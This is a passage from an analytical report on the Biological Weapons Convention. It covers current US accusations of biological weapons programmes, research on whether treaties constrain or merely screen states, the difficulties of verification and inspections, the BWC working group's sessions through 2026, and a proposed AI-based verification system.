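The US government publishes the most detailed current accusations. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, accuses two countries, Russia and North Korea, of currently having a biological warfare programme. It defines such a programme as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or keep agents for possible use as weapons. It uses "violation" when the government has decided that a country broke a treaty and "compliance concern" when it suspects a breach but is uncertain about the facts or the law.

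According to the department, **Russia** "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. The department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and use agents for a range of military purposes. Its public evidence is more modest. Russia is spending millions of dollars on renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that worked on viral weapons in Soviet times, has made it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, and has never mentioned its Defence Ministry sites in its yearly declarations. This evidence fits a weapons programme, but it could also fit a secretive defensive one. Russia rejects the charge. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that when the 2021 edition appeared, Russia's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman complained of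 a "lack of any conclusive evidence" and dismissed the document as "information noise".

The department says **North Korea** "has an offensive BW program" and is violating the same two articles. It calls the programme "dedicated" and "national-level" and says the country has had capabilities since at least the 1960s. Most of the published detail is about what North Korea could do, such as engineer organisms or adapt equipment it has used for chemical weapons. In its only declaration to the other parties, in 1990, North Korea said it had nothing relevant to report.

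The department makes a weaker accusation against **Iran**, that it "has not abandoned its intention" to research and develop agents for offensive purposes. The department thinks Iran could turn legitimate medical and defensive research into weapons production if its leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to preserve that option. If they have, Iran is maintaining its ability to make biological weapons, as Iraq did after the 1991 war. Iran has publicly renounced the weapons. It has submitted only two declarations since 2011, both incomplete.

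The department says **China** "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", including military research on toxins. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever destroyed what it describes as an offensive programme that ran from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s. If the dates are right, China kept the programme for several years after joining the BWC in 1984. China says it has always complied and never had an active programme. The word "previously" in the department's finding suggests that the worrying work is over, but the analysis a page later describes such research in 2024. The department adds that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with weapons applications, but gives no example of China doing so.

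More than 110 countries filed declarations in 2024, many more than in earlier years. But filing is weak evidence that a country has no bioweapons programme, since Russia and China both file every year.

The American judgement of Russia has changed several times. In 2005 the State Department charged that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme, according to Arms Control Today (2005). The department's 2010 compliance report found no evidence that Russia's dual-use research was inconsistent with the treaty, and in 2017 it complained mainly about missing documentation. By 2024 it was again accusing Russia of having an offensive programme. Better intelligence could explain these changes, or different administrations could have applied different standards of proof. Outsiders can't tell which, because some of the findings are in secret annexes.

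The list of suspects has also varied. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that the 2018 edition covered only Russia and that the 2019 edition added other countries. In 2020 the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the new edition for offering little evidence for its charges. In 2003 the State Department said that Cuba had at least a limited offensive research effort, but by 2010 it no longer found any prohibited activity there.

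The charge against Russia still deserves to be taken more seriously than the others, because it starts from a programme that certainly existed and whose military laboratories foreigners have never seen. The case against North Korea rests much more on intelligence that the public can't check.

Russia also makes accusations, mostly about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. In June 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. A Russian general called the material further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC, as Maria Feshchuk (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Vesti. But funding a laboratory does not show that it made weapons.

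Countries outside the BWC attract less attention in these reports. Israel says almost nothing about its capabilities. Egypt has never declared a biological stockpile, and in 2015 the State Department found no sign of activity that the BWC would ban. Syria, the exception, declared in 2014 that it had production facilities and stocks of purified ricin, a toxin that the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers. That convention, which Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, obliges members to declare what they have and admit inspectors.

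## Does the treaty cause the restraint, or would states have held back anyway?

The obvious way to test whether the BWC restrains states is to compare its parties with the states outside it. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the spread of chemical and biological weapons, lists four biological programmes still running in 2010. Russia and North Korea were parties to the treaty, and Israel and Egypt were not. With today's membership, that is about 1% of the 189 parties and 25% of the eight states outside.

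The treaty seems to work wonders, but the gap may have little to do with it. Israel and Egypt have fought several wars with each other, and a government that wants to keep the option of biological weapons has a good reason not to join a treaty that bans them. The same two countries might have had programmes if nobody had ever written the BWC. (The codings are also disputable. The US State Department found no sign of banned activity in Egypt in 2015.)

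A treaty can appear to work even if the states that joined would have complied anyway, which is known as a selection effect. The political scientist Jana von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares it to a drug trial in which people decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick would take it and the healthy wouldn't, so comparing the two groups' health afterwards would reveal little about the drug. Doctors avoid this problem by assigning patients at random, but states can't be randomly assigned to join treaties.

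### Promises that cost little

In the 1990s several scholars observed that states keep most of their treaties even without enforcement, and inferred that enforcement matters less than people think. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They defined an agreement's depth as the amount of change it requires. States will keep a shallow agreement without penalties because doing so takes little effort, but a deep agreement tempts them to cheat, so its penalties must be large enough to outweigh the temptation.

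By this measure the BWC was shallow for Britain, Canada and the United States, which had already given up their offensive programmes. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which had just decided to expand its own programme and went on to break the treaty. Downs and his colleagues would have expected the Soviet violation, as well as compliance by the other three.

A ban on weapons that a government didn't want in 1972 might still become a serious constraint 20 years later, with a war coming and a new leader in charge. Most of the governments that signed the BWC are long gone, so their intentions in signing explain less and less about how their successors behave.

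### Constraining and screening

Von Stein's own evidence comes from Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, which forbids governments to restrict international payments for trade and similar purposes. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII imposed restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that hadn't. In an earlier study, Beth Simmons adjusted for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth, and still found that accepting the article made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

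Von Stein noticed that most of the change came before countries signed. In the four years or so beforehand, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. She suspected that something unmeasured, such as a commitment to open markets, led governments both to sign and to comply. In simplified form, her model has two equations:

*z* = *wγ* + *μ*

*y* = *xβ* + *ε*

Here *z* is a state's inclination to sign and *y* its inclination to impose restrictions. The terms *wγ* and *xβ* represent the influences she could measure, and *μ* and *ε* represent those she could not. If the unmeasured influences that make a state more likely to sign also make it less likely to impose restrictions, *μ* and *ε* are negatively correlated, and a researcher using an ordinary analysis would attribute their effect to the treaty. Among signatories she estimated a correlation of −0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. After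 correcting for it, she found that the treaty reduced restrictions by 13 points in the first year after a country lifted them and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect estimated with the standard method.

Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. Governments sign when they mean to comply, but circumstances change, and a government that has staked its reputation on a promise will try harder to keep it. They also thought the treaty could partly cause the improvement before signing, because governments prepare for a commitment they are about to make.

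Simmons and Hopkins also had technical objections. Von Stein's model contained a variable that identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes estimates from that type of model unreliable. When they changed her model only by adding the correction for selection, the treaty's estimated effect in the first year fell from about 14 points to 10. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time.

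The researchers preferred to pair countries that signed with very similar countries that didn't. They could follow 66 signatories from four years before signing to one year after, and found good matches for 42 to 47 of them. By the year after signing, the treaty had made restrictions 24 percentage points less likely, with a plausible range of 4 to 43. Matching can balance only what researchers have measured, so the paired countries may still have differed in political will.

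Simmons and Hopkins argue more convincingly than their critics that treaties can both screen and constrain states, but their reasons apply less well to the BWC. Exporters notice at once when they can't get foreign currency, so a government that breaks the IMF's Article VIII damages its reputation, whereas one that breaks the BWC can reasonably hope that nobody will notice. The BWC is also bad at screening out states that won't comply. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign once they were already complying, but the BWC's supporters want every state to join, and nobody checks the applicants. Iraq, for example, ratified it while hiding a programme.

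A later study of Article VIII, by the political scientist T. Camber Warren and co-authors, found that governments' compliance depended partly on whether their politics had moved to the left or right. Domestic politics also affected compliance with a weapons ban in South Africa, which started its programme as a party to the BWC. Poor Toulabi writes that civilian control over the military, along with American pressure, eventually allowed the president's office and the foreign ministry to bring the country back into compliance. The treaty had applied throughout, but its effect depended on having people in power who wanted to use it.

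### What treaties achieve in other fields

The broadest review of this research is *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (2022), by the global health lawyer Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but most others did not.

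Two of the review's findings bear on the argument about the BWC, and they support different sides. Where treaties worked, they seemed to do so by changing norms and drawing governments into shared habits, rather than through slower legal processes. This gives some support to the view that the ban changes what states want. But enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to make the unsuccessful kinds of treaty work better, and the BWC has hardly any. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, makes enforcement a main recommendation to governments.

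The finding about enforcement may reflect a selection effect, because governments accept penalties more readily for rules they already mean to keep. The review is also a poor guide to weapons treaties. *International Law's Effects on Health and Its Social Determinants*, the published plan for the research, lists fields to compare such as environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarian law and trade, but not arms control. Most of these treaties also aim to improve things like health or incomes, which can stay bad even if every government complies, whereas a weapons ban succeeds if governments comply.

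The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a closer comparison. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection by estimating each government's general willingness to join treaties, based on the others it had joined. After allowing for that, they still found that NPT members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, six of the 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu listed linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant link. The article discusses whether statistics can answer the question at all.

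Even if the NPT restrains states, the BWC may not, because it has no inspectors. Bressler (2021), in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out Fuhrmann and Lupu's explanation for the NPT's success. They argue that the treaty makes cheating riskier by giving governments information about each other, much of which comes from inspectors. They also argue that a treaty gives domestic opponents something to appeal to, which can work without inspectors. Bressler adds that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. South Africa and the Soviet Union both made biological weapons while they were parties to the BWC.

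### The statistics on biological weapons

Very few researchers have tried the same methods on biological weapons. In the best-known attempt, Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang (2014) tested whether chemical and biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb", a substitute for countries that can't get nuclear ones. They used data from 1945 to 2000 to estimate the chance that a country would start seeking each type of weapon in a given year. They found that once a country had nuclear weapons, its chance of starting a chemical or biological programme fell almost to zero, and took this as support for the substitute idea.

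Poor Toulabi re-examined Horowitz and Narang's evidence and found serious problems. Horowitz and Narang gave priority to American government claims, often at second hand. They listed Bulgaria, Cuba, Laos and Vietnam as seeking biological weapons from 1988 to 1993, relying mainly or wholly on a table in a congressional report that only compiled other people's accusations. The report warned that the table was "in no way to be considered authoritative". Their published article also did not match the file they used for their calculations on several countries.

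The reasoning was also flawed. Most nuclear-armed states in the data already had biological weapons when they got nuclear ones, so they could hardly start seeking biological weapons afterwards. This made them look restrained, even though some kept both kinds of weapon for decades.

Poor Toulabi built a new dataset for 1946 to 2010, which lists ten states that sought biological weapons and six that possessed them. Carus's count of 23 is higher because it covers a longer period and includes "possible" programmes. When Poor Toulabi reran the 2014 analysis with this dataset, nuclear weapons no longer had a significant effect on whether a country sought biological ones. The lack of a nuclear arsenal is therefore a weaker sign of interest in biological weapons than the original study suggested.

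The new data also changed the result for the BWC. In Horowitz and Narang's analysis, the hazard ratio for membership was 0.94, meaning that members started programmes at 94% of the rate of otherwise similar non-members. That difference could easily be due to chance. In the reanalysis, the ratio was 0.21, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Taken at face value, this result means that membership cut the rate of new programmes by about four-fifths.

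Taking this change at face value would be a mistake. Much of it probably comes from the nine countries that Poor Toulabi removed from the list of states seeking biological weapons. Most of them, including Bulgaria, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Libya and Vietnam, belonged to the BWC, so removing them eliminated most of the supposed starts by members. South Africa is the only country left in the data that was a full party when it began its programme. Discovering one secret programme in another member state would double the number of starts by members. Members' programmes are also more likely to be missing from the record, because members have more reason to hide them.

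The analysis counts only new programmes, so the Soviet one, which was decades old in 1975, doesn't count against the treaty. The model estimates separate effects for 11 factors from roughly as many events. It estimates that seeking chemical weapons makes a country 232 times as likely to start seeking biological ones, which suggests how unstable the results are. The analysis also doesn't correct for selection, so even if the ratio of 0.21 is accurate, it could mean only that the states that joined were already uninterested in biological weapons.

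The dates when programmes started are a little more informative. Poor Toulabi counts eight programmes that started between 1946 and 1985, or one every five years, and none from 1986 to 2010. At the earlier rate, about five would have started in the later period, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than 1%. Unless several recent programmes remain hidden, the rate did fall. But it didn't fall when the BWC entered into force. Three of the eight programmes, in Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq, started in the first 11 years after that, a faster rate than before. The fall came around the end of the Cold War, when much else was changing too.

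### Other reasons to hold back

Apart from the treaty and the norm behind it, governments may have held back because biological weapons have little military use, because nuclear weapons deter enemies better, or because they feared retaliation. These explanations predict different patterns in which states start programmes and which give them up.

| Reason for restraint | Who should start | Who should stop, and when | What fits badly |
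|---|---|---|---|
| Little military use | Governments that misjudge the weapons or want them for covert killing | Those whose tests disappoint, whatever the law says | The United States stopped after successful tests |
| Nuclear weapons deter better | States with strong enemies and neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally | States that get nuclear weapons or protection, soon afterwards | The Soviet Union and South Africa had both kinds of weapon |
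| Fear of retaliation | States whose enemies can't hit back | States whose enemies become better armed | Most known starts involved a rival with biological weapons |
| The norm and the treaty | States outside the ban, or indifferent to their reputation | Members, around the time they join or as disapproval grows | The Soviet Union expanded its programme as it joined |

Fear of retaliation is the weakest explanation for why states don't build biological weapons. Poor Toulabi compared the circumstances in which seven programmes started and found that in five cases, Egypt, France, North Korea and Iraq (twice), the country had a long-standing rival with biological weapons. A threat from an armed enemy seems to encourage governments to arm. It may still deter them from using their weapons, as it probably did with poison gas in the Second World War.

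Nuclear weapons better explain why some states stopped. Britain and France both dropped offensive biological research as their priorities shifted to nuclear weapons, France in 1967. In the reanalysis, having a nuclear-armed ally was also associated with a roughly 60% lower rate of new biological programmes, though that estimate, like the one for the BWC, is based on few cases. But most countries have had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally and have never tried to make biological weapons, so nuclear weapons can't be the whole explanation.

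The weapons' poor usefulness explains why Iraq dropped its first attempt in 1978, because the work was going badly. It could also explain why so many countries never showed any interest, but the norm against bioweapons could explain that equally well. Military planners would leave the weapons out of the budget whether they thought them useless or morally repugnant.

Even well-documented decisions tend to have several causes. When Canada gave up its research in 1969, it had a nuclear-armed ally, the public disliked chemical and biological warfare, officials feared embarrassment if their work became known, talks on a ban were under way, and the United States had just renounced biological weapons. Nuclear protection and the norm against these weapons may both have contributed, but there are too few other cases to estimate statistically how much each factor mattered.

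### Governments that wanted chemical weapons

Comparing chemical and biological weapons partly addresses this problem. Until the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, most governments could legally own chemical weapons, but no party to the BWC could legally own biological ones. Disgust at weapons of this sort evidently didn't stop the governments that built chemical weapons in those years. If such governments stopped seeking biological weapons once the BWC existed, the ban may be the reason.

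Poor Toulabi's dates roughly fit this pattern. Israel, Egypt, North Korea and Iraq began seeking chemical weapons between 1955 and 1971, and all four also had biological programmes. Seven more countries began seeking chemical weapons between 1975 and 1985, but only Rhodesia and South Africa also sought biological weapons. The other five, Chile, Yugoslavia, Syria, Libya and Iran, had all signed or joined the BWC.

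This is probably the best statistical hint that the treaty made a difference, but it is based on only 11 countries. Poor Toulabi could not establish when India and South Korea started their chemical programmes, and neither country appears to have had a biological one. If both programmes began before 1975, the contrast is weaker. The thesis counts toxins as chemical weapons when a country already has a chemical programme, so Syria's ricin doesn't appear as a biological case. The US government also remains suspicious of Iran. The later governments may also have decided that chemical weapons were more practical.

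The chemical ban is a clearer example of a treaty constraining a government. France gave up its chemical weapons in 1988, expecting a convention, but continued offensive research so that it could rearm if the talks failed. It stopped the research in 1993, when it signed the convention. If it had simply lost interest in the weapons, it would have had no reason to wait for the treaty. The BWC has no known case as clear. Poor Toulabi finds that the BWC's adoption did not directly lead any state to give up biological weapons, though it may have helped stop others from starting.

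Archival research could settle more than further statistical work. The most useful documents would be internal papers from the 1970s and 1980s showing that officials thought biological weapons would be useful and knew their country could make them, but rejected them because of the BWC or the risk of exposure. If those officials also cited unreliable tests or an ally's nuclear protection, the treaty would deserve less credit. Memoirs and speeches are much weaker evidence because governments tend to present such decisions as wise statecraft.

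Yugoslavia, Chile and Libya would be good places to look for evidence, because each chose chemical weapons but not biological ones, and the governments that made those choices are gone. Researchers may find that nobody there ever proposed a biological programme. Bentley could interpret that as the taboo at its strongest, though a sceptic could attribute it to lack of interest. Still, the absence of proposals would be more informative in these countries than in most, because their officials were willing to consider chemical weapons at the time.

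## Can secret programmes be detected?

The BWC has never had inspectors, so its record can't show how well it would work with them. Supporters of binding verification believe the lack of inspectors explains the treaty's failures. They include the governments of India, Brazil and, at least in its stated policy, China. *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025), part of analyst Richard Guthrie's running account of the treaty's meetings, quotes a November 2025 Chinese policy paper calling for a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism".

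### Making cheating risky

Inspectors could be useful without finding every programme. Suppose a government puts its chance of exposure, *p* in the inequality *B* > *C* + *pL*, at one in ten. Cheating would then be worthwhile unless the loss from exposure (*L*) was at least ten times the programme's net benefit (*B* − *C*). If inspectors raised the chance to one in two, a loss of twice the net benefit would be enough to make cheating not worthwhile.

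Inspections would also raise *C*, the cost of working in secret. A government hiding a programme would have to clean up its declared main laboratories before each visit or build undeclared sites. Both take money and people, and any of those people might defect. Turning inspectors away would look suspicious, whereas today a government can refuse because nobody has a right to enter. Honest governments might also make more accurate declarations. CBW Events reports the argument that states have less reason to keep their declarations accurate without routine visits.

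There is some evidence that inspections can expose secret programmes. UN inspectors got Iraq to admit to its programme, and the British and American experts who visited Soviet sites in 1991 saw through months of preparation to hide the evidence. Smithson, who has interviewed dozens of the inspectors who worked in Iraq, thinks their work disproved the conventional wisdom that biological inspections can't work. Even the prospect of inspections may help, since the Politburo began discussing its biological programme in 1986, when a chemical weapons treaty threatened to bring foreign inspectors into the country.

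But the inspectors in Iraq were dealing with a defeated country, and the visitors to the Soviet Union had a defector's account. Treaty inspectors in peacetime would usually lack these advantages.

### Why sceptics expect inspectors to find little

Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, and ask questions if the figures don't match. This is much harder in biology because, as CBW Events explains, living organisms reproduce and die. The quantity of an organism in a laboratory on the day of a visit may reveal little about the quantity there a month earlier.

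Biological sites also look ordinary from outside. Satellite images of Stepnogorsk, the Soviet anthrax plant in Kazakhstan, showed some bunkers, but the other buildings showed no sign of the huge weapons factory inside. Inspectors would therefore have to go indoors, where companies keep commercial secrets.

A clean inspection report could even do harm. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong. If BWC inspectors saw only declared laboratories, they could also miss a secret programme, and the cheating government could quote their reports to anyone who accused it.

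These are good reasons to doubt that inspectors could ever certify a country as free of biological weapons. Even so, a cheating government might not feel safe, because it wouldn't know in advance what the inspectors would notice. Guthrie points out that doubling the budget for verification would not double confidence in the results, so governments have to decide how much verification is enough. That depends on their aim, since deterring cheating takes less verification than proving that a country has no biological weapons.

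### What intelligence agencies missed

Governments already look for secret programmes with satellites, intercepted messages and informants. Smithson compares the Soviet and Iraqi cases and concludes that Western agencies missed or dismissed valid signs of both programmes.

In 1965 American analysts studied images of the Soviet test site on an island in the Aral Sea. They declined to call it a biological test site, partly because its layout didn't resemble American test grounds and it had no sophisticated airstrip. In Iraq, the planners of the 1991 bombing campaign looked for fences, guard towers and large ventilation systems. They missed Al Hakam, the country's main biological weapons factory, although it stood alone in the desert under heavy guard and was laid out like a known chemical weapons complex. The bombing destroyed an infant formula plant that had no part in the programme and hit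 19 storage bunkers, but none of the places where Iraq had put its filled weapons.

Experts could be just as mistaken about human sources. When Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, described Soviet genetic engineering to American officials, a leading army scientist called his account "sheer fantasy". Intelligence officers did not question Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist, until eight years after he reached the United States.

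Smithson proposes studying a country's politics and institutions as well as its buildings. She would examine the society in which scientists work, the leaders' motives, how they organise the work, the level of science and safety, and military doctrine. Among the more specific warning signs she finds are that Iraq had already used chemical weapons on a large scale, and that Russia keeps its main military laboratories closed to outsiders, still has cultures from the Soviet programme and is spending heavily on the old sites. She also warns against expecting a secret programme to be modern, efficient or militarily sensible. UN inspectors, for example, could hardly believe that Iraq had worked with dangerous agents in buildings without proper containment.

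Her method compares only two countries, and both had programmes, so it can't show how often the signs she identifies would mislead. Authoritarian rule, secrecy and closed military laboratories are also common in countries that have never made biological weapons. She describes one disastrous error by American intelligence, which said with "high confidence" in 2002 that Iraq had an active programme, larger than before the 1991 war. The claim that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories came from a single defector and was false.

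Her most practical finding is that visits can improve remote monitoring. American photo analysts at first objected when UN inspectors in Iraq contradicted them. After the head of the inspectorate arranged for both groups to study the images together, the analysts' interpretations improved.

### When most alarms are false

Any system that looks for a few cheats among many honest states will produce false alarms. In a hypothetical example, four of the BWC's roughly 190 parties are cheating. A yearly check, based on declarations and other records, flags 70% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest states. On average, it would flag about three cheats and nine honest states each year.

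If 4 of 190 states were cheating, a check that caught 70% of cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of innocent states would catch about three cheats (0.7 × 4 = 2.8) and flag about nine innocent states (0.05 × 186 = 9.3). About 77% of the flagged states (9.3 of 12.1) would therefore be innocent, even though the check seems accurate.

Suppose inspectors visit every flagged state and correctly identify 80% of the cheats, but also mistake 10% of the innocent states for cheats.

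| Stage | Cheats still flagged, of 4 | Innocent states still flagged, of 186 | Share of flagged states that are cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 2.8 | 9.3 | 23% |
| After a good follow-up visit | 2.2 | 0.9 | 71% |
| After a visit that wrongly confirms half the innocent | 2.2 | 4.7 | 33% |

The last row matters because the two checks may be wrong for the same reasons. If analysts flag a country because it has a large, secretive biodefence laboratory, the visitors may find the laboratory just as suspicious. A second check helps most when it uses a different kind of evidence.

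Follow-up visits reduce the chance of catching a cheat from 70% to 56%, but they make an accusation much more believable. That should raise *L*, because other governments are unlikely to impose sanctions on a state that is probably innocent. Repeating the first check every year would be a poor substitute, because if each year's errors were independent, three years of checks would flag nearly every cheat at least once, but also about 27 innocent states.

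Choosing whom to check would help more. If all four cheats were among 20 states that already showed signs of determination, the first check would flag, on average, 2.8 cheats and 0.8 innocent states. But many governments would refuse to join a system that singled some of them out. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026 India asked for any verification to apply to all parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". Random visits to every country would satisfy that demand, but inspectors would spend most of their time with states that nobody suspects.

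### How much a state can afford to show

In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why countries so seldom agree to limit weapons when arms races cost them all so much. They argue that monitoring has two conflicting requirements. It must reveal enough for each side to be sure the other is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack.

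Governments can agree on a ban they can check only if exposing cheating requires no more openness than each can safely allow. Otherwise, both may sincerely want a ban and still be unable to agree on one they could check. Coe and Vaynman include Iraq after the Gulf War among their examples. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear that inspectors who learned about his palaces and security services would make it easier for the United States to overthrow him. Some of his obstruction may therefore have had little to do with hidden weapons.

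Detecting a secret bioweapons programme requires extensive access, because inspectors have to see inside laboratories and ask what the work is for. But a country may be able to safely allow only limited access, because a visitor to a biodefence laboratory could learn which diseases the country can't yet detect or treat. Volpe and Vaynman later called this problem the "dead zone".

But neither number is fixed. Inspectors can agree to managed access, in which the hosts cover up equipment or papers that have nothing to do with the treaty. Better instruments could check one narrow point without revealing everything else in a sample. A country with no biodefence secrets and no drug industry also risks little by letting inspectors in. This helps explain why support for verification is wide and opposition comes from a few powerful states.

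### From 21 possible measures to none

In 1991 the parties to the BWC set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study which checks were scientifically and technically possible. The experts identified 21, including some that inspectors could carry out on site and others, such as declarations and satellite surveillance, that needed no visit. In September 1993 they reported that some of the measures would make the treaty more effective. They didn't think any single measure would be enough, but saw promise in combining them. CBW Events writes that nobody has thoroughly examined the technical side of BWC verification since then, so the standard study predates most of modern genetics.

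Its report led to talks on a binding protocol, which ran from 1995 to 2001. The chair's final draft, about 200 pages long, provided for compulsory declarations, visits to randomly selected sites and investigations of suspicious ones, with a new international organisation to run them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further work would not make it acceptable. It argued that the protocol couldn't catch all cheats and that inspections would endanger American defence and business secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the American government thought the protocol would expose too much of American work without revealing enough of what other countries were doing.

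The American refusal ended the talks because the group made decisions by consensus. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) notes that several delegations wanted to continue without the United States. It isn't clear that they would have succeeded. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, a Brazilian diplomat who was in Geneva when the talks ended and chairs the current working group, remembers wide disagreements about many fundamental parts of the text. Other governments that had doubts may not have needed to object because the United States already had.

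### The working group since 2022

The BWC's parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's draft report would set up another working group, open to all parties, to study compliance and verification for about 20 days a year, but it would not create any inspectors. The treaty's staff estimate those meetings would cost roughly $600,000 a year, about 30% of the treaty's current budget. The report would also create one body to advise on science and another to help countries with peaceful uses of biology.

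This is a slow route to inspections. Guthrie expects the new group's results to go to the review conference due in 2032, and serious negotiations to begin only after that, if all goes well.

The group's sessions in 2025 and 2026 show how little the parties agree on:

- **August 2025.** Delegates broadly agreed that verification should start with national declarations, which an international body would then assess. They disagreed about the next step, and some objected to the use of public sources.
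- **December 2025.** The group ran out of time with about half of its draft agreed, and added an extra session.
- **February 2026.** CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes two disputes. Some delegations said that only legally binding measures could work, while others wanted to consider voluntary ones too. The United States wanted to limit verification to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Many others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the promise to share peaceful technology.
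- **August 2026.** The United States questioned the words "legally-binding" again. A Dutch diplomat found a compromise on most of what the new group should study by borrowing language from Article I. By the end, 93.5% of the whole report had at least informal agreement.

The last figure is less encouraging than it looks, because on the first day of the August session several delegations refused to confirm wording they had accepted in private. No part of the report binds anyone until all the parties accept all of it.

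Russia and Iran have raised the most persistent objections. In December 2024 Russia stopped a plan for a special conference to approve the two smaller bodies, and Iran helped to weaken the results of the last two review conferences. A week before the August 2026 session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. But the United States also blocked some passages on its own, including one on fair representation of regions and sexes among the scientific advisers.

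Consensus gives every party a veto, so a government with a secret programme can help write the rules for catching it, or block them. Willing states could instead sign a separate protocol, but it would probably catch few cheats, because the states that joined would mostly be those with nothing to hide. It could still reassure neighbours that joined and make the others explain why they had stayed out.

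UNODA scheduled the group's tenth and last planned session for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. In a video message on the opening day, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the treaty has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports. The outcome was still uncertain when the session opened.

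Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that a few delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol as an obvious choice. That treaty covers only the use of weapons, so a move could improve investigations of attacks but would do little to expose a programme before an attack. Even if the group agreed on its report, the review conference would have to adopt it by consensus.

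### An AI system "that everyone can trust"

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped the UN could play a constructive role. This was a surprise, because the United States had opposed verification for two decades.

Trump spent less than two minutes on the plan. *A very thin gruel indeed*, a commentary on the disarmament blog The Trench, notes that neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining it. Trump named a purpose, a leader and a technology, but did not say what data the system would use, who would run it, whether it would cover military laboratories, or what would happen after it flagged a country.

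In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Fluegel advises governments to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. That was sensible advice in 2025, but the speech doesn't seem to have made American diplomats much keener on inspections. At the 2026 sessions, they were still trying to narrow the scope of verification and questioning whether it should be binding.

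AI could probably help with parts of the work. Smithson expects it to help analyse satellite images and other large data collections. It could also compare declarations with trade records and scientific papers, and detect when a laboratory stops publishing. When Popov's former colleagues suddenly published few good papers, he took it as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research on practical tools of this general kind.

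Such a system would have few examples to learn from. Carus counted at most 23 state programmes in a century, and most of them ended before laboratories kept digital records. Developers could test it on invented cases, but nobody would know its real error rates, and even a good system would flag many innocent countries.

CBW Events raises two problems with trust. If governments train a shared system on secret intelligence, that intelligence might leak. If nobody can see how the system reached a conclusion, the accused country has an easy reason to reject that conclusion. Publishing the evidence behind each alert would partly solve the second problem but make the first worse, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies to software as well as to inspectors. Smithson thinks that inspections would still be needed even with a useful AI system, because inspectors have to collect concrete evidence and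 oversee the dismantling of whatever they find.

### A treaty with inspectors, and still broken

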